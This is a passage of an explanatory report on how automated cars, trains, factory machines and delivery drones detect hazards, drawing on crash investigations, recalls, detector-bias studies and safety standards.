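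According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by a phone, and Uber's weak safety procedures contributed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and avoided her. This shows that the changes address this crash, but a fix developed for a known case may not prevent similar ones. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

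### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise commissioned investigations from a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline.

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds. Its predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit her were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan, but the software did not consider that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of the Cruise car's camera. The software dropped her track 0.9 seconds later and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it. The car sent braking and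 steering commands 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Sources disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Cruise says the collision was unavoidable, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* cites Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted it. But Koopman quotes Exponent as also finding that the car's lack of anticipation was a contributing factor and that braking when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. Stopping from 18.4 mph at 8 m/s² takes 4.2 m, which leaves 0.28 seconds to react. A computer might react that quickly, though no human could. A driver who had seen the Nissan hit her could have started braking well before she entered the lane.

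The worst failure came after the impact, when the car pulled over instead of staying put. According to the Exponent passages quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the lidars' view of the woman was mostly blocked just before the collision, and they could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

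The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It finally stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it attributed to a faulty wheel-speed sensor. Without that diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

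Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, says that the car would have remained stationary with the updated collision software, which corrects the response to this kind of impact. Koopman makes the broader criticism that the software should not have lost track of a person whom another car had just hit a few feet away. A safer rule would treat anyone who vanishes beside the car as still there, and keep the car stationary, until a sensor has detected that the space is empty. The car would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback after a collision.

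### Utility poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a crash. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path, the map had to show no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, and there had to be nothing nearby that the car would avoid anyway. The perception system also had to give the pole a "low damage score".

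The score suggests that the system had detected the pole but rated the likely harm from hitting it as low. A driving system needs such a rating, or it would brake for plastic bags and leaves, but an error in the rating can let the car drive into something it has detected. The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added hard edges around them on its map. The map change works only for permanent objects, so it would not help with a ladder that had fallen off a van.

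Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and covers 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without saying which applied in each crash. A lidar can miss something as thin as a chain, as the earlier calculation showed, but usually not a closed gate.

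Waymo had installed the new software on every car by 26 December 2024. It says the software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but gives no figure. Other companies' vehicles have the problem too. NHTSA's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026) breaks down 127 frontal crashes of automated vehicles, with separate categories for chains and cables, automatic gate arms and downed debris. In one of these crashes, a piece of debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire.

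### Flood water and closed lanes in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy keeps the cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk is high, but does not change how they respond to water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

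Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation is another planning failure, since the software can recognise the cones and still plan a path between them.

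The software update reached all the affected cars by 29 June, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software again, and a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. California barred the cars from its freeways shortly before Waymo issued the next recall, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

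Other companies have had related problems. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating crashes of cars using Avride's driving system, in part because of how the cars respond to stationary objects partially blocking a lane. The agency cited 21 incidents, according to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The resulting recall of 223 vehicles concerns unsafe lane changes (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*), so it does not appear to settle the question about stationary objects. In July, Zoox recalled its robotaxi software because smoke may confuse the cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*).

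### Why a crash does not give a failure rate

A single well-recorded crash can prove that a mechanism exists. The data from the Tempe crash show, step by step, that changing a pedestrian's label could stop the software from predicting their path. We can't tell from these data how often this happened with other pedestrians, because most encounters end without a crash and nobody investigates them.

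The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't give a rate either. The pole recall covered 672 cars because they all ran the same software, and one of them hit a pole. To calculate a failure rate, Waymo would need to know how many times its cars had encountered a pole under the conditions it lists. The national crash reports have the same limitation. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyses 1,493 crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within the 30 seconds before the crash, but a list of crashes leaves out every hazard that a car failed to detect but didn't hit.

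Even a company with all its own driving records may be able to give only a rough estimate. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. One observed event is weak evidence for any narrower range, because by the standard calculation for rare events it is compatible with a true average of 0.025 to 5.6 events over the distance in which it was observed.

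### Are some pedestrians missed more often?

The evidence that detectors miss some groups of people more often than others is strongest for children. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao (2019) found that all 24 leading detectors examined missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024) tested eight newer detectors on street images with more than 20,000 age labels and reported that the share of children missed was about 20% higher than the share of adults missed.

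Size probably explains part of this gap. A child 1.1 m tall covers about 40% as many pixels as an adult 1.75 m tall at the same distance, and is as tall in the image at 63 m as the adult is at 100 m. More training images of children could reduce the rest of the gap, but wouldn't increase the number of pixels a child covers. The risk near a school is the same whatever the cause, because an approaching car has to get closer to a child than to an adult before it can detect them equally well.

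The results for skin tone are less consistent. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that detectors were about 5 percentage points less accurate on pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, from 2023, reported a gap of 7.5% that widened in dim and low-contrast scenes. The revised version emphasises age and no longer lists skin tone among its main findings. Brandao found no significant difference by gender, while *Bias Behind the Wheel* found one at night.

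These studies tested publicly available camera detectors, not the complete systems in robotaxis. Lidar should reduce any effect of skin tone, because skin tones differ much less in near-infrared light than in visible light. Clothes also cover most of a pedestrian's body, and in the IIHS night tests, changing only the clothes could determine whether a car braked hard or not at all. Still, a 5-point gap in camera detection is a reason to test complete systems, particularly those that rely on cameras alone.

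There is hardly any evidence on how often machines miss wheelchair users. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute annotation and bias evaluation in visual datasets for autonomous driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in widely used driving datasets and found that wheelchair users were extremely rare. Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design research centre in Toronto, has described testing experimental driving models with a simulated wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards with her feet. The models chose to drive into her, apparently because they predicted that she would move the other way, and after training on more images of wheelchairs they did so with greater confidence. This is an anecdote about early models, but the mechanism resembles the one in Tempe, where the software predicted movement from a label instead of from what the person was doing.

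Measuring a gap in detection rates between groups of people would take far more examples than most datasets contain. If a detector finds 80% of standing pedestrians and 70% of wheelchair users, a test needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of revealing the difference.

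## Can a machine tell when it cannot see?

A machine that misses a hazard may still avoid it if it detects that its view is poor and slows down. A sensor may be impaired, for example by mud on a lens. An area may be unobserved because a truck blocks a working camera's view of the road ahead. A detection may also be uncertain, as when a dark smudge 150 m ahead is in full view of a working camera but could be either a tyre or a patch of tar. The machine needs different methods to identify each of these problems.

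### Dirty lenses and thick fog

Degradation detection, in which a system monitors its own sensors for conditions that impair them, can start with simple measurements. Software can count saturated pixels to detect glare, or look for parts of the image where all edges are blurred. Dirt also stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves. For a lidar, it can count pulses that return no echo, or only a weak one from the air just ahead.

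These measurements show that something is wrong, but not how far ahead the car can still detect things. Lane markings can help, because they should all have about the same contrast with the road in clear air. Suppose the software measures a contrast of 0.40 for markings 20 m away and 0.22 for markings 40 m away. The fog formula from earlier then gives the density of the fog:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{40-20}\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.22} \approx 0.03\ \text{per metre}$$

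That corresponds to a visibility of about 100 m, but the car can't rely on detecting a tyre at that distance. In the earlier example with the same visibility, the tyre was lost in the noise at 100 m and stood out clearly only at about 50 m. A safe speed has to be based on the distance at which the car can detect the faintest hazard that matters.

The estimate also covers only the air between the car and the markings. A dust cloud 150 m ahead leaves nearby markings sharp, and a car travelling at 110 km/h reaches it in five seconds.

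### Maps that separate "unknown" from "free"

A grid map can represent unobserved space, unlike a list of detected objects, which is the same whether a lane is empty or hidden. When a laser pulse hits a van, the software marks the cells the pulse passed through as free and the cell it hit as occupied, while the cells behind the van stay unknown.

A single occupancy probability per map cell does not always distinguish a cell that no sensor has measured from one with contradictory measurements, because both can have a value of 50%. Some maps therefore store the evidence for "free" and for "occupied" separately and treat the remainder as unknown.

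How much one measurement should count depends on the size of the hazard. Each measurement changes the odds that a cell is occupied:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{measurement}\mid\text{occupied})}{P(\text{measurement}\mid\text{free})}$$

In the earlier lidar example, 71% of scans missed an object 30 cm high at 200 m. One empty scan therefore multiplies the odds of such an object by 0.71, which lowers a probability of 50% only to 42%. Ten independent empty scans would lower it to 3%, but successive scans are rarely independent. A program that marks a cell as free after one empty scan will often be wrong if the object is a tyre, though probably not if it is a car.

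A missing echo is also ambiguous, because the space may be open or the pulse may have hit a surface too dark to reflect enough light. If the software counts a missing echo as evidence of free space, it can remove a black tyre from the map. An echo from the road surface is better evidence that nothing is standing there. Cells without an echo then stay unknown, and the planner has to treat them as possible hazards, as the occlusion-aware planners described earlier do.

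### Calibrated confidence and disagreement

A detector's confidence is well calibrated if 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 are real. Many networks are overconfident, and developers often correct this by dividing the network's raw score *z* by a constant *T*, called the temperature, before converting it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A raw score of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 when *T* is 1. If only 82% of such detections are real, setting *T* to 2 corrects the confidence to 0.82. Developers choose *T* using images that the network did not train on. If those images all show clear days, the corrected confidence can still be badly wrong in fog.

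Another method runs several networks on the same image and measures how far their answers differ. If two of five networks detect a tyre with a confidence of 0.9 and the others detect nothing, the average confidence is 0.36 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.44. A spread this large suggests that the image is hard to interpret, but running five networks takes several times the computation of running one.

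### Why a miss raises no alarm

Low confidence can indicate a doubtful detection, but an object that leaves no trace in the data produces no detection and so gets no confidence score. Suppose a car passes 100 tyres, and its detector reports 75 objects as tyres, each with a confidence of 0.8. Of these, 60 are tyres and 15 are tar. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the reports are correct, but the detector gave no score to the 40 tyres it missed.

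Disagreement between networks has the same weakness. If all five networks miss a tyre, the average and the spread are both zero, as they would be on an empty road. Networks trained on the same images are also likely to miss the same objects.

A system can get a better warning by noticing when it fails to detect things that should be there. Suppose a map lists ten road signs ahead, and the system normally detects 90% of signs at that distance. If misses are independent, it would detect four or fewer only about once in 7,000 times, so four detections strongly suggest that something is impairing or blocking its view. But road signs are large and reflective, so as visibility worsens, the system may stop detecting a tyre long before it stops detecting the signs.

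### A half-hidden stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured the confidence of five detection networks, and the disagreement among them, as a car approached a stop sign. The networks were trained on a general collection of photographs.

In the simulations, the car drove at 30 mph (48 km/h) and needed 25.6 m to stop on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time. An approach counted as safe if the networks' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within that distance of the sign, and then stayed above 0.75. The sign covers more pixels as the car gets closer, so confidence should rise, and a sharp drop alone suggests a problem.

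The team simulated 972 combinations of weather, sunlight and obstruction, then 1,056 more that included harsher conditions and altered signs. Many approaches met the standard. Of the weather conditions, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most. The table shows three of the failures the team singled out and both of its road trials.

| Test | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
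|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.6 m |
| Simulation, rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.6 m, after a drop from 0.68 to 0.55 |
| Simulation, clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Road, 10 mph, person partly hiding the sign | Above 0.75 | 28 m, but lost at 10 m and regained at 7 m |
| Road, 25 mph, person partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13 m |

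In the 25 mph trial, the networks' average output stayed near zero from 39 m to the stopping distance of 19 m, with almost no spread, so they all indicated that there was no stop sign. A human was driving, but by the team's stopping formula, a car that reacted only once the average reached 0.75 would have passed the sign at about 22 mph. The altered sign produced similar agreement in simulation, where the spread narrowed as the average fell to 0.15 about 32 m from the sign.

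Some of this agreement may come from the method. Vassilev and colleagues set every confidence below 0.20 to zero, so five detections at 0.15 would look the same as none. The raw scores might have provided some warning.

In the 10 mph trial, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m from the sign. The team calls this unsafe because a car might release its brakes in response. However, confidence recovered after another 3 m, which took only 1.3 seconds because the driver had slowed to around 5 mph. A tracking program that kept a stationary sign in memory for two seconds would have covered the drop.

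The 0.75 standard is also strict, because if one network misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94 to meet it. With only two road trials, one type of object and no lidar or radar data, the study can't show how often a complete driving system would fail. It does show that networks can agree and still be wrong, including on a real road.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. When Tesla began switching to cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

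On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA initially examined whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility.

By March 2026, the more specific allegation was that the degradation detection fails to recognise a poor view and warn the driver appropriately. On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3.2 million vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

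The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, and does not claim any effect on the other six. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and updated versions, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

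Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's publicly stated remedy is the "direct photon-counting" described earlier, which the company says eliminates the effects of glare. Better image processing can make more of a scene usable, but the car still has to recognise when the image is too poor. In dense fog or dust, too little light from the vehicle ahead may reach the camera for any processing to reveal that vehicle.

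NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 questions. The agency asks how much time passes between the view becoming obscured, the system recognising this, the alert and FSD disengaging. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, whether this caused more misses, and whether Tesla changed the thresholds for its visibility warnings because of photon-counting. If Tesla relaxed those thresholds and the images improved less than expected, the warnings would come later.

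In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The letter requests the reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers. Without a chime, false alerts are less annoying, but drivers can more easily miss correct ones. Tesla could argue that a supervising driver can see fog without an alert, but this argument is weaker for glare, because a driver who lowers the sun visor may have a clear view while the camera does not.

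NHTSA also requests material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. It asks whether public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency wants monthly mileage for each driving mode, from which it could calculate a crash rate, though a fair comparison would also require the distance driven in fog, dust and glare.

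Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on the crashes, the alerts, photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". By early December, the agency had neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

Tesla has started releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users. The company says this version detects potholes and debris more reliably and reduces critical interventions by drivers 25-fold, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla does not give the baseline. Neither claim is about whether the car recognises a poor view in time.

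### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

An alert immediately before a crash leaves no time for a useful response. The table shows what different responses need when a car enters fog at 110 km/h on a wet road. As in the fog example, the car can detect a tyre only 50 m ahead, so it has to slow to 59 km/h.

| Response | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 59 km/h, braking gently at 2 m/s² | 7 s | 166 m |
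| Slow to 59 km/h, braking hard at 4 m/s² | 3.5 s | 83 m |
| Hand over to a driver within 10 s, at constant speed | 10 s | 306 m |
| Stop, braking gently at 2 m/s² | 15 s | 233 m |

Slowing to suit the visible distance is the least disruptive response because the car can continue its journey. To do this, the car needs an estimate of that distance, not just a warning that its cameras are impaired. Until it reaches the lower speed, it may not be able to stop in time for what it detects. Braking harder shortens this period but gives less warning to drivers behind, who may be in the same fog.

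How quickly a driver can take over depends on what they are doing. Someone watching the road may need only a second or two, but Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. The car should slow down during that time. Braking at 2 m/s² for 10 seconds would slow it from 110 to 38 km/h and shorten the distance travelled from 306 to 206 m.

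A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so if slowing is not enough, it has to stop. Stopping in a motorway lane in fog risks a collision from behind, and reaching the hard shoulder requires sensors that can still find it. If the car can no longer detect the lane markings and its heading is wrong by one degree, it will be 4 m off course, more than the width of a lane, by the end of a gentle stop from 110 km/h.

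## How do machines off the road detect such hazards?

Factory machines can routinely stop in response to a hazard, whereas stopping on a motorway is drastic. A robot arm can halt within a fraction of a second, nothing runs into it from behind, and engineers control the lighting and how close people can get. They use that control to require that the sensor respond every time to any object above a stated size, a guarantee no car's detector offers.

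### Light curtains and rated object sizes

A safety light curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams between two posts. When something blocks a beam, the machine stops. If the beams are 4 mm thick and their centres are 10 mm apart, any rod at least 14 mm thick must cover one of them completely, wherever it enters. Engineers call this minimum thickness the detection capability. A 14 mm curtain detects a finger and a 30 mm curtain detects a hand, without having to identify the object.

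A safety laser scanner does a similar job over an area of floor, sweeping a beam in a flat fan. DirectIndustry, an online product catalogue, lists a scanner with selectable object-size ratings from 30 to 150 mm. Its listed range is 6.25 m for surfaces that reflect as little as 1.8% of the light, and 20 m for objects 150 mm across that reflect at least 10%. The longer range is apparently for uses such as early warnings. The road lidar in *AevaScenes* reaches 400 m, but without a guarantee that it will detect a dark trouser leg at that distance.

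Because the machine takes time to stop, the sensor has to be far enough away that nobody can reach the danger first. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard for this, sets the distance as

$$S = KT + C$$

where *K* is the speed of approach, *T* the time from detection to standstill, and *C* how far a body part can get through before the sensor reacts. *KT* corresponds to the reaction part of a car's stopping distance, except that here the person does the moving. For a rating *d* of up to 40 mm, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) mm. *K* is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand, but if that gives more than 500 mm, designers may recalculate with a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s. A machine that stops in half a second therefore needs a 14 mm curtain 800 mm away or a 30 mm curtain 928 mm away.

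ISO (2024) replaced that edition in November 2024. The new formula splits *C* into a reaching distance *D* and a supplement *Z* for measurement errors and similar effects. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, shows that the formula for ratings just above 40 mm starts at 208 mm, the same value the old formula gives at 40 mm. The scale below 40 mm therefore appears unchanged, and both examples should still hold for a curtain that needs no supplement.

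The insurers give the example of a three-dimensional sensor mounted above a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds. The distances include 50 mm for position error and a supplement equal to the rating, because an object may have to enter the zone completely before the sensor detects it.

| Rating | What can reach through | Reaching distance | Total separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | Hand and forearm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
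| 70 mm | Whole arm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | Whole arm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

Improving the sensor's rating from 200 to 70 mm saves only 13 cm of floor, but improving it from 70 to 55 mm saves 48 cm, because the sensor can then detect a person's upper arm.

### Certifying cameras, radar and coarse depth sensors

*Safety of machinery* (2022), a specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers cameras that watch a fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard, and treat anything that hides part of it as an object. The test pieces are rods that represent fingers and hands, tapered shapes that represent arms and legs, and a 200 mm sphere that represents the thickness of a body. The camera must detect the pieces at any speed up to 1.6 m/s, and manufacturers have to consider black, white and retroreflective surfaces. In the IIHS night tests, the Honda and Mazda failed to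 brake for reflective strips.

To meet the specification, the device must also switch the machine off within 5 seconds if dirt reduces the camera's detection capability, and within its normal response time if dirt removes that capability altogether. The machine must likewise stop if objects too small to trigger the camera could hide a larger one.

A coarse sensor can earn a rating if its maker claims only that it detects larger objects. The 8 × 8 depth sensor from the first section has zones about 20 cm wide at a distance of 2 m. A 200 mm sphere centred where four zones meet fills less than a fifth of each, so the sensor would have to detect the sphere in zones that are mostly background. If it did so reliably, it could have a 200 mm rating, which in the German example requires 61 cm more floor than a 55 mm rating.

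How a sensor is certified depends on its technology. Three-dimensional lidars come under the laser scanner standard, and stereo cameras have their own specification for ratings up to 200 mm. IEC (2023) covers radar, but only for detecting the whole body of an adult in a factory. Texas Instruments, which makes radar chips, describes tests in which the radar must detect either a person or a corner reflector, a metal shape with an echo of known strength, while obstructed in various ways. Sensor types without their own specification fall under a general standard, IEC TS 62998-1, which defines tests for indoor and outdoor use, according to BSI, the British standards body.

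Three-dimensional systems share a weakness with cars. Their detection zone has to stop above the floor, or they would report the floor as an obstacle. The German insurers' research institute had 43 pupils aged 14 or over try to crawl under an invisible zone. With a gap of 300 mm, which the 2010 edition of the standard allowed, 41 of them succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 did, and at 200 mm only one did. The new edition limits the gap to 200 mm unless a risk assessment justifies 300 mm.

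Neither the stereo nor the radar specification covers sensors on moving machines. BSI (2024) lists a calculation for mobile machines among the additions to ISO 13855. Stopping distances show why these machines tend to be slow. A factory vehicle travelling at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², needs 2.6 m to stop. Someone walking towards it covers another 3.7 m in that time. The total of 6.3 m would use up the entire protective range of the scanner described above.

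### Trains that cannot stop within sensor range

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so trains brake much more gently than cars. The table applies the earlier stopping-distance formula with a one-second reaction time and illustrative decelerations. The last column gives the height of a 50 cm cube in the *TruckDrive* camera's image at that distance.

| Train | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Height of cube |
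|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunting locomotive | 25 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 55 m | 35 pixels |
| Freight train | 100 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 799 m | 2.4 pixels |
| Passenger train | 160 km/h | 1.0 m/s² | 1,032 m | 1.9 pixels |

If the passenger train detected the cube at 400 m, it would still be travelling at 128 km/h on impact. Bends shorten the view further. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 m, trees 10 m from the track block the view of any sensor on the train beyond about 280 m.

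Human train drivers can't stop in time either, so railways rely mainly on keeping the track clear. Signals keep trains apart, and fences keep out people and animals. Some British level crossings use radar and lidar to check that the crossing is empty before a signal lets a train approach. These sensors are close to the hazard and have a fixed background, like those in a factory. A detector on the train would be a poor replacement for fences, but it could still trigger the horn or reduce the speed of a collision.

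Researchers have tried to extend the range of onboard detection on trains. SMART, a European project that ran until 2019, combined several kinds of camera with a laser scanner and aimed to detect obstacles 1,000 m ahead. More recent work in Germany by Deutsche Bahn and Siemens includes driverless movements between sidings and platforms, where low speeds make detection much easier.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, the 2025 train study from the first section, also covers shunting and uses cubes as test obstacles. The researchers ran 56 simulations of a locomotive in a Munich freight yard in sunny weather. They tested eight track situations, each once without a cube and once with each of six cube sizes from 500 to 3,000 mm. The software under test groups lidar points into clusters and stops the locomotive for any cluster in its path.

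The largest cubes caused the most trouble, so a system that detects the smallest required object can evidently still miss one as large as a freight wagon. Detection worked for cubes up to almost 2 m, then began to flicker, and with its default settings the software did not cluster the larger cubes at all. This may be because clustering programs often reject clusters above a maximum size, and a 3 m cube returns about 36 times as many points as a 50 cm cube at the same distance.

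Cubes beside the track caused needless stops. The digital map described the 1.5 km route with only 27 points, so the software placed these harmless objects in the train's path. If the points are evenly spaced, straight lines between them stray about 2 m from the rails on a curve with a 200 m radius.

Tests with simple shapes exposed both faults quickly, which is a good reason to use them. But in one of the published scenarios the cube was only 10 m away, so the method has not yet been tried at the distances that make rail detection hard. Even the smallest cube is also taller than a person lying between the rails.

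### Wires and other aircraft

Drones and helicopters fly through mostly empty space, but they can hit cables, which are among the thinnest hazards. At 100 m, a cable 1 cm thick is 0.4 of a pixel wide in the *TruckDrive* camera's image. If a pixel filled with cable differed from the sky by 10 units of brightness, this cable would change each pixel by only 4, which is less than the 5 units of noise in the earlier tyre example. Averaging over 400 pixels along the cable would cut the noise to 0.25 units, making the 4-unit change 16 times the noise. The software has to search for long straight lines to benefit from this, and trees behind the cable can spoil the calculation.

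Stereo cameras mounted side by side have particular trouble with horizontal wires. One stretch of wire looks like the next, so the software can't tell how far the wire has shifted between the two images. Lidar can measure the distance, but if its beam is 10 cm wide at 100 m, nearly nine-tenths of the light misses a 1 cm cable. A smooth metal cable reflects radar like a mirror and may return a strong echo only when the radar faces it squarely. Some helicopters carry receivers that detect the electromagnetic field around live power lines, but a fibre-optic cable has no such field and may contain no metal.

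Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has hit such cables at least twice. On 18 November 2025 in Waco, a drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery and then made a controlled landing, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. On 20 November 2026, another drone hit a cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. The drone lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a garage or shed and got caught in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the NTSB are investigating. The drones release packages from about 13 feet (4 m), so each had presumably descended past the cable's height shortly before hitting it.

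Other aircraft are larger, but they approach fast. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, a 20-second warning requires detection at 2 km. At that distance, a light aircraft with a 10 m wingspan is 19 pixels wide in the *TruckDrive* camera's image, but its fuselage is only about 3 pixels high. Software that detects movement is also less effective, because an aircraft on a steady collision course stays at the same place in the image and only grows. Radio broadcasts of an aircraft's position avoid these difficulties, provided the other aircraft transmits them.

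Avoiding one hazard can lead to another. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes an Amazon test in Oregon that February. An employee flew a small drone above an MK30 drone hovering over a delivery area, where the team had deliberately placed a cart. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but struck the cart. After landing, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

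### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in daylight, calm wind and 10-mile visibility. Nobody was hurt. The times below come from the NTSB's factual reports, which the independent website NTSB Reports reproduces in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

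| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Ground crew scan the area from a rooftop and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane, 1.25 miles from the drone base |
| 09:47:24 | First drone leaves the base |
| 09:49:03 | First drone's data end about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | Second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends about 160 feet east of the crane |

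Amazon's ground crews scanned for obstacles each morning and again around midday. The crane went up about half an hour to an hour after the first scan and stood for nearly two hours before the first impact. More frequent scans would have reduced the time a new obstacle could go undetected, but not eliminated it.

The second collision was easier to prevent. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data had ended, and flew the same route. A rule that closed a route whenever a drone disappeared on it would have kept it on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, said that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem".

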